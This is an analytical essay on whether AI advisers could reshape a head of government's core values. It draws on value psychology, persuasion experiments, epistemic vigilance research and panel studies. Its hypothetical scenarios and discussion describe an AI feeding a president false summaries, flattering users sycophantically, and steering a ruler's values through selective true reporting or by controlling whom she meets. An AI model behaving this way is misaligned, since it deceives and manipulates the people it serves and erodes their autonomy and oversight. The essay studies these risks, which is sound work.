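# Whether core values resist persuasion, and what that means for rulers advised by AI

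## What it would mean for an adviser to change a ruler's values

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or want by communicating with them. Psychologists and political scientists have measured its effects for decades, mostly on narrow matters such as whether a leaflet wins votes or a speech shifts opinion on a tax. They know less about whether it can change an adult's core values, the broad goals (security, power, care for others) that a person uses to rank options across many situations.

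Members of the British House of Commons already appear to write speeches with the help of AI, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that current AI systems moved people's political opinions further than champion debaters did. The persuasive conversations in that experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes, but a head of government who relied on an AI adviser might talk with it every day for years. Researchers disagree about what that would do to the person's values, partly because they don't always distinguish between different kinds of change.

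### One president, four histories

A hypothetical president wins office after a series of bombings, and she ranks national security above civil liberty. In her first month she signs a law that lets the police hold terrorism suspects for ninety days without charge. She also starts to consult an AI system every morning, at first about briefings and appointments and later about whether she is doing the job well. Ten years later, the law comes up for renewal and she lets it lapse.

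Her old allies say that she has changed. They may be wrong, because at least four histories could lie behind the decision.

She may have learned something true. The AI's summary of the court records showed that the police had charged few of the people they held, and that the bombers recruited among the families of those held without charge. She wants a safe country as much as she ever did, and she drops the law because it makes the country less safe.

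She may instead have the facts wrong. For months the AI falsely told her in its summaries that the bombers had disbanded, so she saw no further use for the law. An accurate intelligence report could quickly restore her support for it. In this case she is an AI-misinformed ruler, one whose core values are unchanged but whose picture of the facts comes from AI and is wrong.

The briefing on the morning of the decision may instead have focused on letters from the detainees' children, so that for a few hours the ruler gave liberty more weight than usual. The following week she signed a wiretapping bill without hesitation.

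In the remaining history, her ranking itself has reversed. She now puts civil liberty first when she judges the wiretapping bill, the border police budget and the prosecution of a newspaper. She would still do so if she had an accurate intelligence report, and after months without the AI. Only in this history is she an AI-reshaped ruler, a person who holds decisive political power and whose core values have changed lastingly under the influence of the AI systems advising them. She would not be one if a second bombing campaign, rather than the AI, had reversed her ranking. The term applies whatever the direction of the change, so a civil libertarian whose AI adviser taught her to put order first would also be an AI-reshaped ruler.

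Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, draw similar distinctions using the example of a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead that person to believe, falsely, that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure them into the view that economic needs come first, even though they see the forest accurately and had cared about it. Or the person might be short of time and let the AI draft a public comment that does not match their position. A president who signs whatever decree the AI drafts is in this last situation. Her decrees can drift away from her values without her values changing, so a change in her government's conduct is weak evidence that her values have changed.

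### Beliefs, attitudes and core values

In the case of the misinformed president, a belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the bombers have disbanded. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one object, such as the detention law. Core values are broader than either, and the standard account of them comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, serve as standards for judging people and events, and are ranked by importance. He also calls them beliefs about what is worth wanting, and says they arouse feeling. For example, people who prize independence grow angry when somebody threatens it.

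Schwartz identifies ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one action can often serve both. An action that serves one value tends to frustrate those on the opposite side. The ten values fall into four groups, with hedonism (pleasure for oneself) on the border between openness and self-enhancement.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty, challenge) | Conservation |
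| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint, obeying norms), tradition (respect for custom) | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (status, control over people and resources) | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (welfare of those close by), universalism (welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

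Schwartz reports this structure in samples from 67 countries. People differ widely in which values they put first, but nearly everyone's values seem to be organised around the same conflicts. A value's importance is therefore relative to the person's other values. If someone says that everything matters enormously, we can't tell which values they put first until two of them conflict.

The president's ranking is such a collision, because Schwartz's questionnaire lists national security among the items for security and freedom among those for self-direction, on opposite sides of the circle. Support for civil liberties is a political value, one level up from these basic values. In *Basic personal values underlie and give coherence to political values*, Schwartz, Caprara and colleagues (2014) asked adults in 15 countries about political principles, including civil liberties (everyone should be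 free to act and think as they see fit). They predicted that people who prize self-direction, universalism and benevolence would favour civil liberties and that people who prize power, security, conformity and tradition would oppose them. The data supported this in the 12 countries without a communist past. A ruler who values both power and security thus has two reasons to be unenthusiastic about civil liberties.

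The link between basic values and political principles is loose, though. In those 12 countries the ten basic values explained between 17% and 39% of the variation in a political principle, depending on the principle. Vecchione, Caprara and colleagues, in *Voting and values*, questioned Italians before and after the 2006 election and found that people's votes went on to change their political principles, including civil liberties and law and order, but not their basic values. If the president comes to speak warmly of civil liberties, that could likewise be a change in political principles but not in basic values.

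A value can also change while its label stays the same. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the ten values into nineteen, separating the security of society from the security of the person. An adviser could lead a president to care about her own safety instead of her country's while she still gave the same speeches about national security.

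The president who read the children's letters and signed a wiretapping bill a week later illustrates a shift in active value priorities, the weights a person gives to values during one judgment. Context can change these weights for minutes or hours. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found such a shift after conversations with AI. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire each time. For the middle dilemma, some participants talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, under a prompt that named no values and barred the AI from recommending anything. The others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. Compared with the readers, the participants who had the conversation shifted towards personal goals such as success and status. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma,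 which everyone handled without AI.

There is no agreed number of weeks after which a shift in values counts as lasting. Rahman and colleagues mention an earlier half-hour exercise, aimed directly at values, whose effects researchers could still detect four weeks later. Moods rarely last that long, but core values usually last much longer. For a ruler, the sensible tests are whether the new ranking of values shows up in unrelated decisions, and whether it persists after factual errors have been corrected and after a long break from the adviser.

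### Persuasion and other ways to move a ruler

If the head of the army threatens a coup unless the president renews the detention law, and she renews it, he has coerced her. If a neighbouring state offers her a cheap loan to renew it, it has given her an incentive. In both cases she acts differently while wanting what she wanted before, and she will go back to her old course once the threat or the loan disappears. Persuasion aims to change her view of the matter through what she hears and reads. Philosophers often reserve the word for honest argument, but experimenters use it more loosely for any communication meant to change someone's view, even if it contains falsehoods. The debate relies on the experimenters' evidence.

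Changed circumstances are harder to separate from persuasion, because they can alter values without anyone making an argument. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes how people come to care more about goals they can reach and less about goals that life blocks. Security and power are exceptions, because people value them more when they suffer hardship and upheaval and less when they live in comfort and safety. A president who took office amid bombings might therefore care less about security and power after ten years of peace, whatever her AI adviser wrote to her.

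An AI adviser can also change a ruler's values by changing her circumstances. Suppose the AI plans her diary and for ten years fills it with generals, so that she seldom meets a defence lawyer or an opposition politician. If her concern for liberty weakens as a result, the AI has changed her values without arguing for the change. We can learn almost nothing about this route from persuasion experiments.

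A superhuman persuader is a system that reliably changes minds more than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions. It need not be able to convince every person of every claim. In online debates about AI, "superpersuasion" sometimes also covers blackmail, bribery and drugs, which makes the concept more plausible but less useful. Superhuman persuaders in the narrower sense exist, at least for short text conversations about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and could win £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

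The comparison between AI and human persuaders depends partly on what "the same conditions" means. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI that beat them. A president would face the AI at full speed, so it makes sense to keep the audience, topic and medium the same and count speed as part of the persuader's skill. More important for a president, the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and they were trying to change attitudes.

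### How researchers measure change

Experiments on persuasion usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasion effect is the average difference afterwards between the people somebody tried to persuade and a comparison group. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the comparison group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. An effect of 10 points can mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move at all, so we can't tell from the average how far one particular ruler would move.

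Studies that use different scales need a common unit, and the usual one is Cohen's d: the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread. If two groups differ by 5 points and the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.25. By convention 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Rahman and colleagues found shifts of 0.31 to 0.43 points on their values questionnaire. Those look tiny, but people's answers did not spread far either, and the shifts correspond to a d of 0.37 to 0.51. (They used a close variant, Glass's d, which takes the standard deviation from the comparison group alone.)

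Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again 5 to 10 months after the conversation. Among those who answered, the persuasive effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it remained. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5% of the original, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Researchers measure core values mainly with a questionnaire of short portraits. One describes a person who wants to be rich and own expensive things, another a person who likes to do things in an original way, and respondents mark how much each is like them. Researchers then correct for each respondent's average answer, because they want to know how much weight the person gives each value relative to the others. To follow values over time, they often report rank-order stability, a correlation that measures how well people keep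 their positions relative to one another. A correlation of 1 means everyone keeps the same rank, so whoever cared most about security at the start still cares most at the end, while 0 means the starting order doesn't help predict the final one.

Rank-order stability compares people with each other on a single value, whereas a value hierarchy ranks one person's values against each other. If every minister in a cabinet used the same AI system and moved ten points towards security, rank-order stability would remain perfect. Measurement error has the opposite effect and makes values look less stable than they are. In the 15-country study by Schwartz and colleagues, the same people's answers on two occasions correlated at only 0.65 to 0.75, so a correlation of 0.7 across a decade could reflect very little real change.

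Researchers built all these measures for groups. Nobody can compute a correlation for one president, and she is unlikely to fill in the questionnaire. Her biographers would have her record over many unrelated decisions and some idea of what she knew when she made them.

### The two arguments

The sceptic about AI-reshaped rulers relies on three premises.

1. People check what others tell them. They compare a message with what they already know and consider whether its source is competent and means well. Psychologists call these checks epistemic vigilance.
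2. Adults' core values are stable over many years.
3. When researchers measure persuasion, the effects are small and mostly fade.

The sceptic concludes that a ruler's core values will hold, even against a superhuman persuader. The opponent answers with four premises.

4. Epistemic vigilance yields to earned trust, and an adviser that has been useful every morning for years has earned a great deal of it.
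5. Long exposure to particular people and institutions has changed adults' values in the past.
6. Small shifts can add up, so long as some part of each one lasts and the process does not reach saturation, the point at which further persuasion on the same matter adds little or nothing.
7. A ruler's position removes correctives, such as colleagues who contradict her and the ordinary consequences of being wrong.

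From these the opponent concludes that years of private, personalised advice could leave a ruler with values that came from the adviser.

Premises 2 and 5 can both be true if most adults keep their values and a minority in unusual settings do not. The dispute is then about whether a ruler with an AI adviser belongs to that minority. Premises 3 and 6 can also both be true, because premise 3 rests mainly on single conversations or short series of them, while the president has had more than three thousand.

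The sceptic's premises also concern different things. Premise 1 is mainly about beliefs and premise 3 is mainly about attitudes. Only premise 2 is directly about core values, and it describes people who had no AI adviser. To reach the conclusion, the sceptic must assume that if an attitude is hard to change, a value is even harder to change. This assumption is reasonable, and the case of the Italian voters fits it. It is weaker for influence that works by changing the president's surroundings, because that doesn't require persuading her by argument.

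The opponent's argument has a different gap. Premises 4 to 7 show at most that an adviser could change a ruler's values, not how often this would happen or which way the values would go. Sycophancy, the well-known tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, may even support the sceptic's case, because a sycophantic adviser would spend ten years assuring the president that she was right to put security first.

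## Epistemic vigilance and the claim that people are hard to fool

The sceptic's first premise, that people check what others tell them, comes from cognitive science. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the paper, later argued in a review of the evidence, *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), and a book, *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), that people are much harder to fool than philosophers, politicians and many psychologists have supposed. If he is right, a ruler already has strong defences against a persuasive adviser, perhaps strong enough to withstand a superhuman one.

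### How people check what they hear

The theory starts from an evolutionary argument. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, so listeners who believed everything would be worse off for listening. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Mercier says that such listeners would have evolved to ignore one another, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. Yet people rely on each other's words for almost everything they do, so they must be good enough at telling reliable messages from unreliable ones to make listening worthwhile. This conclusion is about averages, so it allows for many individual failures, and it may not hold for kinds of speaker that our ancestors never met.

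Vigilance is compatible with a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them and can do so because everyone pays a little attention to everyone else. This checking takes almost no effort until something looks odd.

The simplest check is on the content of the message. To understand a sentence, a listener has to call up some of what she already knows, and this exposes contradictions. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You are sure that medical training takes many years, so you must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest revision that removes the contradiction, which usually means giving up whichever belief they hold less firmly. People who think little of the source reject the message.

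Listeners also judge the source. A reliable informant must know the truth (competence) and intend to share it (benevolence). Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. Mercier, for example, would trust his brother in most matters but not in a poker game. Judging people topic by topic takes effort, however, and Sperber and colleagues concede that listeners often rely on a general impression. In one experiment they describe, people rated the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second, and the ratings correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit.

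When a speaker expects disbelief, she can offer reasons, and the listener can then check whether accepting the premises but rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent. Mercier and others have given people logic puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Most people first give a wrong answer with great confidence, but change their minds quite easily once someone shows them a good argument.

Some of these abilities appear early. Two-year-olds often contradict statements they believe to be false, and three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate and kind. Adults are cautious with advice on matters of fact. When someone gives a different estimate of the length of the Nile, people move on average about a third of the way towards it, although moving halfway would make more sense if the other person is equally well informed. The wider theory is less secure than these findings, and Sperber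 and colleagues call several of their assumptions "rather speculative".

### Omnivores and tired listeners

In his Reason article *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, a short version of his book's argument, Mercier rejects the common view of deception as an arms race in which manipulators evolve better tricks and listeners evolve better defences. On that view, humans would have started out gullible and added layers of scepticism later, so exhausting or distracting listeners should disable the newest layers and make them credulous again.

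Mercier thinks our ancestors were stubborn and became more open to influence as they evolved. Other apes accept very little from one another. Adult chimpanzees do not follow a pointing finger even when its meaning seems obvious to us, while human babies understand pointing soon after their first birthday. He compares other apes to koalas, which eat only eucalyptus leaves and refuse even those when they lie on a flat surface. Humans are more like rats and other omnivores, which need dozens of nutrients, so they must try many foods and therefore be careful about what they eat. On this view, openness and vigilance evolved together, and a person whose more recently evolved mental mechanisms stop working becomes stubborn.

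If the arms race model is right, an AI adviser could persuade a president of almost anything during a late-night crisis, whereas if Mercier is right, she will stick to the opinion she already had.

The best-known evidence for credulity comes from experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues. They showed people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "a ghoren is a jug", and told them a moment later whether each was true. Some participants had to respond to a tone as they were told, and they later tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people believe first and doubt afterwards, if they have the mental capacity. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a ghoren was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the procedure in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good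 father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) offers a more direct test. People usually give other people's opinions less weight than their own, and time pressure did not reduce this conservatism. That counts against the arms race account, but it supports only half of Mercier's prediction, because time pressure should also have increased the conservatism and did not.

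### Prisoners and converts

The Korean War was a harsher test. Chinese and North Korean captors starved American prisoners, beat them, kept them awake and made them study communist texts. When the war ended, 23 of about 4,400 prisoners, roughly 0.5%, chose to go to China instead of home. American newspapers treated them as proof that brainwashing worked, but Mercier thinks that probably none were real converts. They had collaborated in the camps to win favours and expected courts martial if they went home. Their fear was reasonable, since one prisoner who did return received a ten-year sentence and prosecutors sought the death penalty for another. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied the programme, also judged it a relative failure given the effort the Chinese put into it, according to the sources collected in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*.

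This is good evidence that abuse does not convert people, but weaker evidence about persuasion in general. Refusing to go home is an extreme step, and we can't tell from the number who took it how many of the others returned with somewhat different opinions. The captors were also enemies who beat the prisoners they were teaching, so the prisoners had almost no reason to think they meant well. Mercier himself observes that interrogators do better when they build trust and draw a suspect into discussion. An AI adviser would be far more like these interrogators than like a camp guard.

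New religious movements come closer to the president's case, because their recruits were free to leave. The sociologist Eileen Barker tracked what happened to people who attended weekend or overnight programmes of the Unification Church (the "Moonies"). Two summaries of her figures, both quoted in *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, differ on the early stages but agree closely on the final outcome.

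| Stage | Guests at two-day retreats (Barker 1984, as summarised by Iannaccone) | 1,000 guests at overnight programmes in 1979 (Barker 1989) |
|---|---|---|
| Joined for more than a week | Fewer than 25% | 8% |
| Still members later | 5%, full-time, after one year | Fewer than 4% after two years |

Fewer than one in 200 people who visited one of the movement's centres were members two years later, even though it was one of the more successful movements of its time. The church did not kidnap recruits, starve them or deprive them of sleep, and Barker found its lectures no more trance-inducing than those at many universities.

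Most people, then, can spend a weekend with enthusiastic strangers and come home unchanged. The figures are much weaker evidence about the few who stayed, whose experience resembles ten years with an adviser. Some sociologists, including Benjamin Zablocki, have continued to defend a theory of brainwashing that most of their colleagues reject. Recruitment statistics don't settle that dispute, because a group could be very bad at attracting people and still have a large effect on those who remain.

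The usual explanation of why people stay in a movement raises another difficulty for the sceptic. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'* concludes that conversions typically last when the organisation gives its members something they value. Mercier gives a similar account of religious conversion: people join because they like the company, the shared activities or the chance to help others, and adopt the doctrine afterwards. If that is the usual order, a movement can begin to influence people without first persuading them. A president would keep an AI adviser because it writes good briefings, and her opinion of its outlook need not affect that decision.

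### A ceiling set by the listener

Defenders of vigilance often draw the larger conclusion from this evidence that listeners set a limit on persuasion. A persuader can only offer messages, and listeners accept a message if it fits what they already think, comes from someone they trust, or comes with reasons they can follow. Once a persuader has found the best available reasons and earned as much trust as possible, being more clever doesn't help. Listeners aren't moved by an argument too intricate to follow, and if they suspect a trick, they stop changing their minds altogether. A machine far more intelligent than any human might therefore persuade only slightly better than the best human does.

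Mercier applies this to AI. He says the gap between an untrained writer and an experienced journalist is larger than the gap between that journalist and the best possible language model, so most of the possible gain from good writing has already happened. He also thinks the main limit on persuasion is attention. There are already more articles on any subject than anyone will read, and if an AI wrote a political book more persuasive than any human's, very few people would read it, and most of them would already hold strong views.

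Some participants in online debates about AI also argue from natural selection. People who could win others over have gained allies and mates for a very long time, so evolution has had ample opportunity to improve human persuasion. Skill at higher mathematics brought no comparable advantage, so machines have more room to surpass people there.

The argument from attention is sound for mass persuasion but has little force for a ruler. A propagandist has to capture the attention of millions of people who would rather watch something else, whereas the president starts the conversation with her adviser herself every morning. Mercier accepts that personal argument would be more powerful than published argument. He expects that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their particular objections. Mercier doubts only that anyone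 could do this for a whole population, which an adviser to one ruler doesn't need to do.

The evolutionary argument has a different weakness, which is that selection could improve human speakers only within human limits. A person can hold one conversation at a time, forgets much of what she hears, and needs sleep. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI lost its advantage over elite debaters when it had to write at human speed and length, which is consistent with this point. The best humans may be close to what is possible word for word, but a machine can supply many more words, facts and answers in the same time. The long history of persuasion also doesn't show how much further a listener could move, because selection acted on speakers and listeners at once. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, an anthropological critique of Mercier's book, argues that vigilant audiences have driven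 deceivers to more elaborate performances, and cites competition among shamans as an example.

Persuasion probably has a limit, since persuaders must work with what listeners will accept. But Mercier's own theory implies that the limit depends on how much the listener trusts the speaker and how long they have to talk. The prisoners and the retreat guests show the limit for captors and for strangers.

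### What a long-serving adviser could get past

Mercier thinks people can be persuaded, but he writes that overcoming their resistance "takes long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". Among colleagues, friends and relatives, he thinks, people mostly change their minds when they should. Many people in Western countries have come to support gay marriage over the past forty years, apart from any change due to generational replacement, and he credits this partly to repeated conversations with people they knew. He also cites an experiment in which canvassers talked to people at home for 20 minutes about transgender rights and had a small but detectable effect on their attitudes. He can imagine many such conversations adding up to a large change, but doubts whether anyone could provide enough of them. He says he knows little about language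 models, so he is not a confident guide to whether AI could.

After ten years, the president's adviser may meet all of his conditions. It has given her thousands of accurate briefings, so she has reason to trust it and evidence of its expertise. It can offer arguments on demand and answer each of her objections. Repetition may also help, because experiments by Trouche and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to opinions they have met repeatedly. The theory of vigilance therefore predicts that she will be unusually open to the adviser's views.

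It is harder to say how far that openness would extend to her core values. Sperber and colleagues' account of the checks suggests several ways that trust earned on factual questions could carry over to values.

One is that people rely on general impressions. The AI has been right about court records, harvests and the intentions of neighbouring governments, but that doesn't make it an authority on whether security matters more than liberty. A careful listener would keep the two kinds of question apart, but busy people often don't. The president could also check the AI's harvest forecast against the harvest, but no later event would show her that its view of liberty had been mistaken.

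A long relationship also changes the beliefs against which the president checks new messages. Sperber and colleagues describe how a speaker who expects resistance can first supply information that the listener will accept on trust, so that the conclusion then seems to fit. Over ten years an adviser could do this on a large scale, with or without any intention to persuade. Suppose that in the early years the AI reports, correctly, that the police rarely charge the people they detain. Later it describes several countries where emergency laws outlasted the emergency. Later still it remarks that the greatest threat to the republic now comes from its own police. The president would have rejected that remark in her first month in office, but by her eighth year it agrees with most of what she knows about the subject, because most of that knowledge came from the same adviser.

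This example changes the president's beliefs, and a ruler whom an AI has informed, wrongly or correctly, could reach the same point with her values intact. But the check on content may be weaker for values. A false report clashes with something the president believes, whereas an appeal to give liberty a little more weight may give her no contradiction to notice, since she, like nearly everyone, already cares about liberty to some degree.

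The theory partly supports the sceptic. When a message conflicts with a conviction, the listener tends to give up whatever she holds less firmly, and a ruler's deepest commitments are presumably among the things she holds most firmly. If the AI told a president that national security was unimportant, she would probably lower her opinion of the AI. Vigilance should therefore protect her core values quite well against an open attack, but less well against an adviser that never provokes a conflict.

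Sperber and colleagues also describe a case in which people don't reject claims that openly conflict with their own beliefs. Some religious leaders and intellectual gurus have such inflated reputations that followers trust them more than any source whose reliability they have checked for themselves. When the guru says something that makes no sense to them, they assume it has a meaning they haven't grasped, and defer. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* discusses how people come to defer like this, using the example of a community of believers that didn't welcome dissenters. An AI that regularly out-forecast a government's experts could conceivably gain a guru's standing with a ruler, although a guru's followers usually also keep up one another's faith.

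Comparing the AI's advice with that of other advisers ought to help the president, but less so if those advisers rely on the same AI. According to Mercier, people consistently have trouble noticing when several informants got their information from the same place. If the finance minister, the chief of staff and the head of intelligence all prepare for meetings with the AI system that the president uses, the president may hear its opinion four times and count it as four opinions.

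Mercier's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared the general worry to the way food companies design snacks to exploit evolved tastes that once led people to a healthy diet. Mercier replied that things are less bad than one might expect, because even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. But many people become overweight through a small surplus repeated daily for years, and the sceptic would need some reason to think that values do not drift in the same way.

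### Whether the checks work on a machine

Some philosophers doubt that vigilance accomplishes much even between humans. Kourken Michaelian argued in *The evolution of testimony* that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and that listeners' checking adds little. Research on lie detection supports him to some extent. Sperber and colleagues accept that people are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training, and even when the liar is three years old. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, answered that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant, much as shoppers might be honest largely because shops have guards. If so, a low rate of detected lies doesn't show that vigilance is useless. Listeners can also check a statement against what they know or against the speaker's record, which doesn't require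 reading the speaker's behaviour.

Neither position should reassure a ruler much. If Michaelian is right, the president depends on her adviser's honesty and can do little to verify it. If Sperber is right, she is safe to the extent that the adviser, or whoever controls it, stands to lose something when she catches it deceiving her. Mercier similarly thinks people trust news because someone's reputation will suffer if it proves false. The company that supplies an AI system also has a reputation to protect, but this deters false statements that someone eventually exposes much better than it deters consistently selective reporting of true ones.

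Maynard (2026), who works on technology and society at Arizona State University, suggests a more specific reason why vigilance might fail with chatbots in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*. He hypothesizes that chatbots have real qualities that people read as signs of reliability, but that these qualities don't carry the same information in a machine. He calls them "honest non-signals", and they worry him more than lies or malicious design. For example, a person who explains a difficult subject fluently has usually studied it, so listeners have learned to associate fluency with knowledge, but a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Similarly, a person who is patient and attentive is spending effort that could have gone elsewhere, which is some evidence of goodwill, while a chatbot can be patient with everyone and give up almost nothing.

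Maynard describes two further routes around epistemic vigilance. Users may ask an AI whether an argument is good or a source deserves trust, and so stop judging for themselves. And because developers train chatbots partly on human approval, the systems tend towards sycophancy, without the usual signs that a flatterer wants something.

Maynard and Mercier disagree less than they seem to. Maynard says that vigilance is a search for reasons to doubt, and that people provisionally accept a message when they find none, while Mercier says that people resist new ideas by default. But the resistance Mercier describes arises mainly when a message conflicts with what the listener thinks or plans. *Traditions of Conflict* makes the same observation as a criticism, since on Mercier's account people may be quite credulous about claims that suit them. A daily briefing consists mostly of statements that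 the president has no prior reason to reject, so Maynard would expect her guard to be down for much of it.

Nobody has tested the hypothesis directly, and Maynard says it is meant to generate research, not to report established results. The indirect evidence is weak in places. He cites a study of 666 people by Gerlich, in which those who used AI tools more often were less inclined to think critically, but he points out that people who dislike critical thinking may use AI more. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded humans measured short-term changes in attitudes, not lasting failures of judgement. People may also learn to discount a chatbot's fluency, as they learned to discount advertising over the twentieth century.

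Maynard also expects vigilance to survive when the user has been warned about the system, has caught it making mistakes, is comparing it with other sources, knows the subject well, or knows that she is making an important decision. Several of these conditions would hold while the president weighs the renewal of the detention law with an intelligence report on her desk, but few would hold on an ordinary morning when she asks the AI how she should think about a quarrel in her cabinet.

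## How stable adults' core values are

A president who lets her guard down on ordinary mornings might still keep her values. The sceptic's second premise is that adults' core values are stable over many years, whatever people hear in the meantime. Researchers test this with panel studies, in which they ask the same people the same questions months or years apart. Surveys that compare young and old people at a single moment can't test it. Older people give more weight to security and tradition than younger people do, but that could mean either that people change as they age or that each generation grows up with different values and keeps them.

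### Following the same people for years

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) reports on 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years and describes their value priorities as highly stable. Other papers give the rank-order correlations on which such descriptions are based. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) uses answers from 270 people in their twenties, surveyed three times, four years apart. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) uses answers from 1,599 Dutch people on seven occasions between 2008 and 2020. The table also includes a German panel from *Measuring the four higher order values in Schwartz's theory* and some shorter studies summarised in *Age and gender differences in the value development of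 Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu).

| Source | Time between answers | Average rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Short studies, in Smallenbroek and Stanciu | Six weeks | 0.75 |
| Short studies, in Smallenbroek and Stanciu | One to two years | 0.56 |
| German panel, in *Measuring the four higher order values in Schwartz's theory* | One year | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | Four years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
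| Leijen and colleagues | One to three years | 0.53 |
| Leijen and colleagues | Twelve years | 0.44 |

The correlations don't fall steadily as the interval grows, partly because the questionnaires differ, so comparing figures from a single panel is more informative. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation was 0.53 between one interview and the next and 0.44 across all twelve years. If real change had caused the whole gap between 0.53 and a perfect 1, and had continued at the same pace, the correlation would have dropped to about 0.02 after six intervals. It dropped only to 0.44, so most of the gap must come from noise that affects every interview, such as careless answers and passing moods. If that noise lowers every correlation in the same proportion, and real change lowers it a little further with each interval, the Dutch figures imply that people's positions in 2008 and 2020 would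 have correlated at about 0.8 without the noise. This rough estimate suggests that the raw figures make values look much less stable than they are.

Power had the lowest twelve-year correlation of the nine values in the Dutch panel, at 0.38. Its correlations between consecutive interviews were also among the lowest, so the questionnaire probably just measures power less precisely than most of the other values.

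For a single president, how she ranks her own values matters more than how she compares with other people. Leijen and colleagues also correlated each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, so the typical person's list looked much the same after twelve years. However, a quarter of the participants scored below 0.47. One scored −0.97, either because their ranking had almost reversed or because they had filled in one of the questionnaires the wrong way round.

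Younger adults' values change more than older adults' do. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.48 for Millennials and 0.64 for Baby Boomers. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years, and found that all the values they measured kept changing up to age 40. Smallenbroek and Stanciu later analysed 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 and found that values still changed somewhat in late adulthood, though less than among the young. They also criticise the earlier Dutch analysis for including only people who took part every time.

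Dropout is a problem for all panel studies. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) began with 7,453 Australians and had 2,875 left for its comparison two years later. Those who stayed were older and cared more about security and following rules. If people whose lives are in upheaval are more likely to stop answering surveys, panel studies will make values look somewhat more stable than they are in the whole population.

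Lake and colleagues' main finding, which supports the sceptic, was that the more important a value was to someone, the less it tended to change over the two years. Strong personality traits, by contrast, were about as stable as weak ones. The researchers suggest that people act more often on the values they put first, and that acting on a value strengthens it. A president who has put national security first for decades, and built a career on it, would then be hardest to move on that value.

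### Settled dispositions and active updating

Sociologists have debated the stability of a much wider range of opinions and habits. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, describe two rival models of how people answer the same question year after year. In the settled dispositions model, people reach adulthood with a fixed tendency to answer in a certain way, and news, arguments and moods move their answers away from it only temporarily. In the active updating model, people adjust their last answer, so each change lasts until something else changes their answer again.

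The two models make different predictions once a person has answered three times. Imagine a voter who rates a detention law at 2 on a five-point scale, and at 4 two years later. If she updates, the best guess for her third answer is 4, because her first answer is out of date. If her disposition is settled, 2 and 4 are equally good readings of the same fixed tendency, and the best guess is 3. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

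predicted third answer = a + b × [w × second answer + (1 − w) × first answer]

The weight w (φ in the original notation) is 0.5 if the older answer is as informative as the newer one, and it approaches 1 if the newer answer makes the older one redundant. The number b measures how predictable people's answers are overall, and a is the same constant for everyone.

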